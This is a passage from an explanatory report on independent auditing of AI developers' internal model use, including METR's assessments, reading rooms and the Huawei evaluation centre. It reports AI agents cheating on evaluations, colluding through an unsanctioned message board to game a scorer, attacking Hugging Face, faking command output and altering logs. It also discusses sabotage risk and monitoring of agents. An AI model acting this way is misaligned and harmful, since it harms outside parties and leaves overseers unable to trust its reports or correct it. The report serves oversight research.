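That evaluation also showed that an auditor can end up relying on company information when its own tests fail. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other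 benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Later agreements have made companies more accountable for what their staff tell auditors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of an assessment that Apollo Research began arranging with OpenAI in November. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Formal confirmation makes OpenAI accountable for the information, though the information can still be wrong. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

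### The terms of the pilot

Any of the four companies could leave the exercise for any reason, without public notice, until it had approved the use of its unpublished information. METR disclosed this option, which it called a "silent exit", in a footnote to its summary.

A silent exit makes it easier for a company to agree to take part, but makes the published results harder to interpret. If six companies had joined and two had left after METR found serious problems, readers would have seen a report on the remaining four and not known about the other two. There is no evidence that this happened, but the terms would have allowed it.

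Companies could also redact their unpublished information or have METR present it anonymously. METR told readers about redactions or anonymity only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so it did not mention that companies had removed some interesting supporting details. Anonymity can protect a company's plans, but an overseer who learns that an unnamed company has a problem does not know where to intervene.

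The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before planned publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This arrangement gave METR more independence than earlier agreements, which required it to submit some reports for approval.

The change did not apply to every later evaluation. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out a month after the four-company report. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it says their review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on unpublished information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

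METR also chose to omit from the four-company report some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It challenged redactions only when it had relatively strong grounds, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, which a regulator would have wanted when deciding which company to inspect first.

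### Whether METR can afford to offend the companies

METR needs the companies' permission for this work, and under voluntary arrangements they can refuse to let it return. In the footnote that set out the terms, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced the pilot's design and some smaller decisions. A reader commenting on that footnote argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

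METR wrote in the same footnote that it stood by its conclusions despite these pressures. It also said that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

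METR relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use a significant amount of free access to developers' models. Its funding removes one reason to please the companies, but METR still needs them for access to unreleased models and internal information.

The report is some evidence that METR was willing to criticise its hosts. METR found that agents at all four companies could plausibly start rogue deployments. This was unwelcome publicity for each company, but it did not put any of them at a disadvantage against the others. The most detailed criticism concerned Anthropic, which had let a METR researcher look for weaknesses from inside. If openness leads to worse publicity, other companies have less reason to offer the same access.

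Ajeya Cotra, one of the two researchers who led the report, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Other scientists could then form their own views and notice when an evaluator had been too friendly to a company. They would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they would not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

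This only works if companies allow evaluators to publish the evidence. Because Anthropic redacted parts of the October 2026 assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can use the table to see where the gaps are, but not to check METR's reasoning.

### The planned repeat

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. As of 5 December, its home page and list of updates showed no second report on the four companies. A new round could be under way in private, since the first report appeared about two months after its assessment window closed.

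METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. But the risk assessments and reviews that METR published that autumn each covered a single company. They included the October assessment of Anthropic's research pace and a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI has since announced plans for two more assessments with METR.

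These studies can go deeper than a questionnaire sent to four companies, but they do not update the industry-wide findings. METR warned in May that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months. An overseer relying on the four-company report is therefore using evidence that METR expected to become outdated quickly.

### Access after an incident

METR got a closer look at internal use after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym began cheating together and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did and why.

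Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the opening of the report, reproduced on the blog beSpacific (2026). Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the findings that OpenAI provided about 1,300 agent transcripts with raw reasoning and arranged conversations with staff. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI.

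In the four-company assessment, METR had tested models on its own tasks and asked the companies how they used the models internally. In this investigation, it could read records of what agents had done inside a company. Greenblatt and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded from the agents' reasoning that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it.

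In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately created false output by pretending to run one command while running another. The cases the investigators found were easy to notice. Agents also altered some activity logs, but the investigators saw no successful changes to the logs from which OpenAI produced the transcripts. If the agents had been able to change those logs, even full access to the transcripts might have given the investigators a false account.

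METR wants investigators to have more than transcripts and interviews. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it also wants them to be able to run every model involved, recreate the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes. Transcripts mainly show how an incident unfolded, and these steps could help explain its cause.

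OpenAI's agreement with the investigators covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration related to the attack. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the security breach, and how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were. An overseer would need to know all of this to decide whether OpenAI could safely continue.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the incident to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An evaluation tied to public releases would have missed this model. The investigation covered little outside 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as relevant. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, before METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In that evaluation, METR had counted OpenAI's extensive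 monitoring of internal use and its willingness to share incidents as reassuring. Greenblatt's summary does not make clear whether OpenAI knew about the boards by then.

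## Reading rooms for code, data and confidential reports

Much of the evidence about internal use is in company records, such as the transcripts that Greenblatt and colleagues read at OpenAI. A developer can let outsiders read these records without giving them copies by setting up a reading room, a supervised room with a locked-down computer. Lawyers and governments have long used such rooms to examine companies' source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write.

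### How a reading room works

The host loads the material onto a computer with no open network connection. Visitors sign in, leave their phones outside, and read or search the files. They may take limited notes but not copies, and the host reviews any extract they want to take away.

Microsoft agreed to detailed rules of this kind in a copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against it and OpenAI. The publishers wanted to inspect data that Microsoft had used to post-train OpenAI's models. (Post-training is the later stage of training, which turns a model that merely continues text into a useful assistant.) The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) sets these rules:

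| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Before the visit | The publishers name each visitor five business days ahead, and each visitor signs a confidentiality agreement |
| On arrival | Visitors show photo identification, sign a log of when they enter and leave, and bring in no phones, cameras or drives |
| At the computer | Visitors view and search the data, and can ask Microsoft to install extra software with seven days' notice |
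| Taking notes | Visitors use a separate computer, may not copy the data or encrypt their notes, and take the notes out under supervision |
| Taking extracts | Visitors save short passages in a special folder, and Microsoft has seven business days to release them or object |

If Microsoft objects to an extract and the two sides cannot agree, the publishers can ask the court to decide.

The publishers' experts could also run automated searches over several days, because Microsoft, if given notice, had to make a reasonable effort to keep the data available around the clock. Their notes could include statistics such as the number of matches or the size of a file. An auditor of internal use could, for example, search a year of activity logs in the same way and take away only the number of agents that had permission to start training runs.

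The order also protects some of the visitors' secrets. Microsoft can watch them only from outside the room, and only to make sure they do not record, copy or transmit the data. It must also provide an unmonitored room nearby with internet access. But the searches run on Microsoft's laptop, and the order doesn't forbid Microsoft from examining the search history afterwards. The log shows when people came and went, but not what they read. A stricter host could record every file a visitor opens, which would help trace a leak but would also show the host what the visitor suspects.

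### Searching OpenAI's training data

OpenAI first let outsiders view its training data under a 2024 agreement with lawyers for a group of authors that included Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. According to Futurism, a technology news site, the lawyers had to work in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer without internet access.

OpenAI gave The New York Times and the Daily News two virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one) on which to search its training data for their articles. In a letter to the court on 20 November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers said that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. They said OpenAI's engineers had erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines on 14 November. OpenAI recovered much of the erased data but not the folder structure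 and file names, so the newspapers could no longer use it to show where their articles had gone into the models. The lawyers added that they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

OpenAI's lawyers replied two days later that the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's configuration. They said the change had removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage, and that there was no reason to think any files were lost.

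On either account, the newspapers had kept important work on a machine their opponent controlled. Auditors can reduce this risk by taking their notes out at the end of each day, as Microsoft's order allowed four months later, but search results that contain the data itself have to stay behind.

Later disputes in the litigation were over logs of what OpenAI's models had written for users. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, according to the law firm Duane Morris's *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that ongoing duty in October. In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's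 Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An overseer of internal use might need a similar power to preserve records, because an auditor cannot read logs that the company has deleted.

Unlike most auditors, the newspapers also knew the exact text they were looking for, so a program could find it in a collection far too large to read. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has been given too much freedom has no exact text to search for, and first has to learn how the company organises its records.

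### Source code at the Huawei centre

The British government relied on a reading room for much longer. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to look for security flaws in equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British telephone and internet operators. The centre belonged to Huawei, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board checked the centre's competence and independence. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

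Both the government and Huawei had to trust the centre's new premises. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), government security teams judged the premises secure enough for the centre's work, and Huawei's headquarters accredited them to hold all of its source code. In 2018 the centre's staff of about 38 completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators.

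These results show that outsiders can find serious problems by reading a company's code on premises the company approves. This work required a permanent staff with rare skills, and new recruits worked under escort for about six months while they waited for clearance.

### Matching the code to the running software

The centre had more trouble determining whether the code its staff had examined was the same code that was running in British networks. Operators install binaries rather than source code. A binary is a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source code. Establishing binary equivalence means showing that a binary in use corresponds to the source code under review.

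In principle, reviewers can compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the operator's binary. The simplest way is to compare fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's entire contents. Identical files have identical fingerprints, and changing a single character produces a completely different one.

Suppose that the compiler also writes the time of compilation into each binary. The fingerprints in this example are invented, and real ones are much longer:

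| Binary | Source code | Time in the file | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in the network | The code under review | 09:14 | 7c1e |
| Reviewers' first attempt | The code under review | 16:40 | b82d |
| Reviewers' second attempt, with the clock set to 09:14 | The code under review | 09:14 | 7c1e |
| A binary with a hidden function | The code under review and one extra line | 09:14 | 40fa |

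The first attempt differs from the network's binary only in its time stamp, but the fingerprints differ as much as they would if someone had added a hidden function. The reviewers get a match only by recreating the original conditions, which for real products include the compiler, settings and components as well as the time. The board accepted files that were not identical, as long as reviewers could explain every difference.

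The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), it failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei agreed in December 2016 to provide all of it. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018 that every package Huawei delivered again in 2017 contained more code than before, which means the reviewers had been working from incomplete packages for years.

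The centre's reviewers could rarely reproduce Huawei's binaries, even with the full code. The company's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its outdated compilers could produce different results from the same code, and components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. By early 2018 the centre and Huawei could rebuild one product reliably, but no British operator could install that version.

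By the 2020 report, the centre had verified eight product builds. Each had required special work, because Huawei's normal process still did not produce binaries that outsiders could check. Operators also used different versions of the same product, so in 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. The board continued to offer only "limited assurance" about the equipment because of these problems and the poor quality of the code. NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

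In its *Annual Report 2021*, the board said progress on binary equivalence was in line with expectations, and Huawei had promised to extend it to all the network products it sold in the UK. The government had already decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. It has since replaced the board with what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

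An AI auditor would face the same problem after reading the software that monitors a developer's agents or controls their permissions. The code in the room may be sound while staff run an older version, or one with an exception for a particular team. One possible solution is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the code it is running. A match would confirm that the auditor had read the right code, but the auditor would still have to judge its quality.

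### Why weights are different

A programmer can read source code line by line and work out what it does, but nobody can do this with a model's weights. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years, and the reader would still not know how the model behaves, because each weight has an effect only in combination with the others and with an input.

The auditor therefore has to run the model, which an inspection laptop cannot do. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, far more than a laptop's memory. If the model uses all of them for every token, it needs roughly two trillion calculations to produce one token, which may be only part of a word. The host would have to connect the reading room to a cluster of specialised chips and provide software for running tests and reading activations. The auditor would then be using an interface like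 those Bucknall and Trager proposed, but from inside a guarded building.

Without such hardware, an auditor could still take a fingerprint of the file that holds the weights. If it later matched the fingerprint of the file that staff were using, the auditor would know that the model was the same, but not what it could do. The fingerprints would no longer match after any further training, because even a slight change to one weight produces a completely different fingerprint.

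### Anthropic's unredacted risk reports

Documents are a better source on models' use and effects, because companies write down how their staff use models and what they think the results are. METR read confidential versions of Anthropic's risk reports for reviews it published in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, and later reviewed the company's August 2026 report.

Anthropic shared the documents with a small team at METR under a confidentiality agreement, rather than in a physical reading room. The team could discuss the documents with Anthropic's staff in a private chat channel, and Anthropic checked each review before publication.

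In the first report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, such as secretly undermining safety research inside the company. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the report's full text, a critical review by another team at Anthropic, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also filled in an assurance checklist similar to the one METR had given OpenAI for GPT-5.

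Part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. METR later said that its questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications.

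METR had less success checking the answers independently. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies to the checklist, and Anthropic invited volunteers. By publication, METR had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the replies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models.

#### Judging the redactions

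METR asked four questions about the passages that Anthropic removed from the public versions: how much they covered, whether the stated reasons for removing them were right, whether the need for secrecy outweighed the public's interest in seeing them, and whether they mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

In October 2025 the redacted passages concerned training methods, data filtering, differences between models and the state of internal research. METR found the redactions reasonable, but asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed about differences in capability between models, because METR's own conclusions depended partly on those differences. Anthropic added some details.

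The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR considered them justified on balance, but thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. It also said that a passage removed for "public safety reasons" concerned operational security as well.

METR's opinion is useful because readers cannot make these judgements themselves. But it covers only text that Anthropic wrote into the report and then removed. METR did not assess whether the report should have included other facts that Anthropic disclosed only in private correspondence.

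#### Where the evidence fell short

For the Opus 4.6 review, METR asked more than two dozen questions. Some answers resolved its objections, while others raised new doubts. For example, Anthropic disclosed that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

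METR agreed that the overall risk was very low, but it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It also found very limited evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally answered differently, and Anthropic had then contacted them to clarify their answers.

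METR returned to this survey in its May review, which found it to be weak evidence about risk. This time METR had the questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations. The lowest answer employees could choose was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have counted as a "no". One table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", wording that might have encouraged low answers. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, although the report counted that person as a "no".

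An outsider with only the published summary could not have found these faults. But correcting them would not have settled AI's effect on the pace of research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without replacing researchers, for instance by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in May but said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It was reassured by its own tests and by Opus 4.6's months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. A model kept for internal use has no such record, so an auditor would depend much more on the documents.

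The documents revealed things about internal use that no test of the model could have shown. For example, Anthropic's automatic monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, covered 10% of activity. METR recommended bringing this closer to 100%, and also suggested a broad analysis of how staff used AI systems and what opportunities for sabotage this created.

Anthropic could veto publication of the March and May reviews, though it let METR say publicly that they were under way. Its checks led to only one change, in March, when METR reworded a minor point to reveal less about how training had changed. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information. Anthropic said it largely agreed with the October 2025 reviews, though it did not accept every criticism.

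### Who chooses what the auditor reads

When METR published its first review, it warned that its current practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". For many claims, it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. A dishonest developer could leave out a damaging document, answer a question too narrowly, or steer the auditor towards loyal employees.

The Huawei centre could compare the code it had with the software in British networks, and so it eventually discovered that its code was incomplete. Auditors who read a file of internal reports have no such outside source to check it against, although interviews with staff can partly make up for this.

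It also helps if the overseer chooses what to examine. In 2021 the board called it "vital" that NCSC could decide freely which products the centre analysed, after a contractual matter had limited that choice in practice. The centre still depended on Huawei to send the hardware and software it requested. In 2019 Huawei was late with eight of 57 requests, and one delay held up a review.

For METR's reviews, Anthropic wrote the argument, picked the initial evidence and decided how to answer requests for more. An auditor could make selective disclosure harder by choosing at random which weeks of activity logs to read, but only if the developer agreed. METR had no way to compel Anthropic to provide more evidence, whereas the publishers in the copyright case could ask a judge to order Microsoft to produce more data.

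## Auditors working inside Anthropic

An auditor who works inside a company depends less on documents the company selects, and can ask for the data behind a claim and question the people who produced it. Anthropic gave METR this kind of access in 2026. METR published the main result, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November. It covers how much Anthropic's use of its own models speeds up its research.

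### Terms of access

In the earliest arrangement, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's agents and keep them secure, according to an account METR published in March 2026. Anthropic gave the tester substantial access to those systems, and its employees answered questions throughout. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

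Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to assess research speed. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, which they did mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic widened METR's access two weeks before that work ended. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators see roughly what its own risk assessment teams see.

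An auditor who has to request each item needs to know what to ask for. Suppose a team has given its agents permission to start training runs and has discussed this only in a chat channel. The company's policy on agent permissions wouldn't reveal this, but an auditor who can search the company's messages might find the discussion if the search covers that channel.

### What METR saw

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes METR's list of what Anthropic shared. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. The list includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each stage, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR also saw staffing figures and employee surveys.

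One useful item was the date each model became available to most employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this date puts a model the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones. An overseer who watches only public releases will date each advance too late and miss some models.

The team could not browse freely. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) says that the company denied some. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models for this assessment, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their scores. In the four-company exercise, METR had run its own tests on unreleased models but knew much less about how each company worked.

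METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic withdrew this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's snapshot of how it allocates computing power and says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures in future. METR's assessment does not verify the figures in the snapshot. Verified figures could also help an auditor check for completeness.

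### How much faster the models are improving

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and gradable results. Most of the team supported this conclusion.

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score. This helps because any one benchmark stops measuring improvement once models answer nearly every question correctly.

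METR measured acceleration by comparing how quickly the scores rose in two periods. If a company's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, progress would be 1.9 times as fast in the second period. But the result depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. If the models had gained 13 points a year before October 2025, the same recent progress would give a ratio of only about 1.5.

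METR's figures, as Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report them, vary with the method:

| Analysis | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

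The confidence interval accounts for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of which models to include. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

METR got a lower figure when it included other developers' models, and it gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

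Inside access made the most visible difference by letting auditors see unreleased models' scores. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, a reader could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. This is much harder to argue once the newer internal models are included, because they continue the faster trend. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9.

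### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The models could be improving faster for reasons other than AI's help, such as more staff or computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that other factors unrelated to AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

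In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Staff also answered informal polls by reacting to a chat message with an emoji, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

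A researcher who works 12 times faster does not make the company's models improve 12 times faster, because experiments still have to wait for computers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how the two figures might fit together:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that power. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra assumed two to three times.
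2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, which makes the rate of improvement proportional to √(labour × computing power). With no extra computing power, labour has to rise fourfold to double the rate and ninefold to triple it.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the company needs still more labour to keep up the faster pace. Cotra's final estimate was about tenfold.

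This is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, because Cotra's assumptions are rough and the polls were informal.

Karthik Tadepalli changed one of these assumptions and reached a different conclusion about AI's share. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a similar formula:

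rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its computing power to match, progress doubles. With the extra labour alone, progress rises by only 46%, because 2^0.55 is about 1.46. Tadepalli concluded that AI's share of the acceleration was below 50% after accounting for the extra computing power.

An overseer who wanted to slow this kind of research would need to know who is right. If computing power for experiments causes much of the acceleration, a rule limiting that computing power would be effective, as Tadepalli argues. METR had evidence about AI's share of the acceleration that might help settle the argument, but Anthropic redacted it.

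### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and could tell readers where redactions mattered. These terms gave METR more freedom than it had in March and May, when Anthropic could stop METR from publishing its reviews at all.

Anthropic had the right to remove material, and it took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that competitors could use it to speed up their own work. METR found some of the gaps hard to describe without revealing the removed material, but it described every important one, either in its table of what it could and could not discuss or where the gap occurred in the text.

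The accounts by Bot Mutiny, Radar Digital, Lorica and Cotra show roughly where the gaps are. (Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is a short summary of the assessment.)

| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Are the models improving faster? | AECI scores and the range of estimates | Intermediate measurements from training |
| Are the training methods improving faster? | No separate figure | Estimates of progress in the methods |
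| How much does AI contribute? | A rough share of 80% | Detailed estimates and much of the reasoning |
| Will the acceleration continue? | METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year | Details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |

Readers can check METR's work best on the first question, where they have a number, an interval and a list of things that would change it. On the other questions, readers mostly have METR's opinion. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

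The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. The reason is more convincing for some items than for others. A detailed account of what is holding back Anthropic's research could help a competitor avoid the same problems. A single figure for AI's share of the acceleration seems less useful to a competitor, and METR did publish that figure. The disputed cases fall between these two examples, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can judge them.

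### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 allows a more exact measure of what inside access adds, because METR read the private version and could compare it with the public one. METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on the same day as the assessment. Brinsa sets out the difference:

| Version | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research |
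|---|---|
| Public report | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private report | A central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, though "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from figures in the private report | 1.97, according to one leading indicator |

The public sentence matched the company's central estimate, so an auditor looking only for false statements would have had nothing to report. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was, so a reader could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

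In Anthropic's defence, it thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely.

The factor of two matters because it appears in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Cotra explains that the version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause.

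METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report alone would have given readers little reason to suspect this.

METR's estimate of "about twice as fast" does not by itself show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have included a slow stretch. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate, which would make the ratio smaller. Cotra nonetheless concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

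### What Anthropic says

Anthropic presents inside access as a substitute for publishing everything. In its October update, it said it wanted to be publicly accountable, but some information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Outside evaluators would see this information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. The November assessment provided the conclusions but much less of the evidence.

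Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. The policy accepts either basis, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without accepting that its current models had already doubled the pace. It is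 not publicly known whether METR's findings influenced the change.

### What the auditors remember

Anthropic can keep its weights and documents on its own computers, but it cannot stop METR's staff from remembering what they have read. Protecting that information requires rules about who learns it and how they behave afterwards.

METR starts by limiting how many people know about sensitive work. It labels chat channels and documents with one of six confidentiality levels, closes sensitive projects to staff who aren't working on them, and makes a separate, secret copy of its analysis software for each test of an unreleased model.

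These barriers seem to have applied to the assessment of Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra had helped lead METR's four-company report, but she did not work on this assessment or see the unredacted version, so her published comments rest on the same evidence any other reader has. Limiting access this way protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means fewer of METR's own experts can check the reasoning.

METR also trains its staff to avoid accidental leaks. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. Its policy warns about some less obvious ones:

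- The name of a meeting can appear on a screen outside the room.
- Someone who takes part in a public prediction market may reveal what they know through their forecasts.
- A denial can give away as much as an admission. If METR's staff always denied having access to a company's new model when they had none, then a refusal to answer would show that they did.

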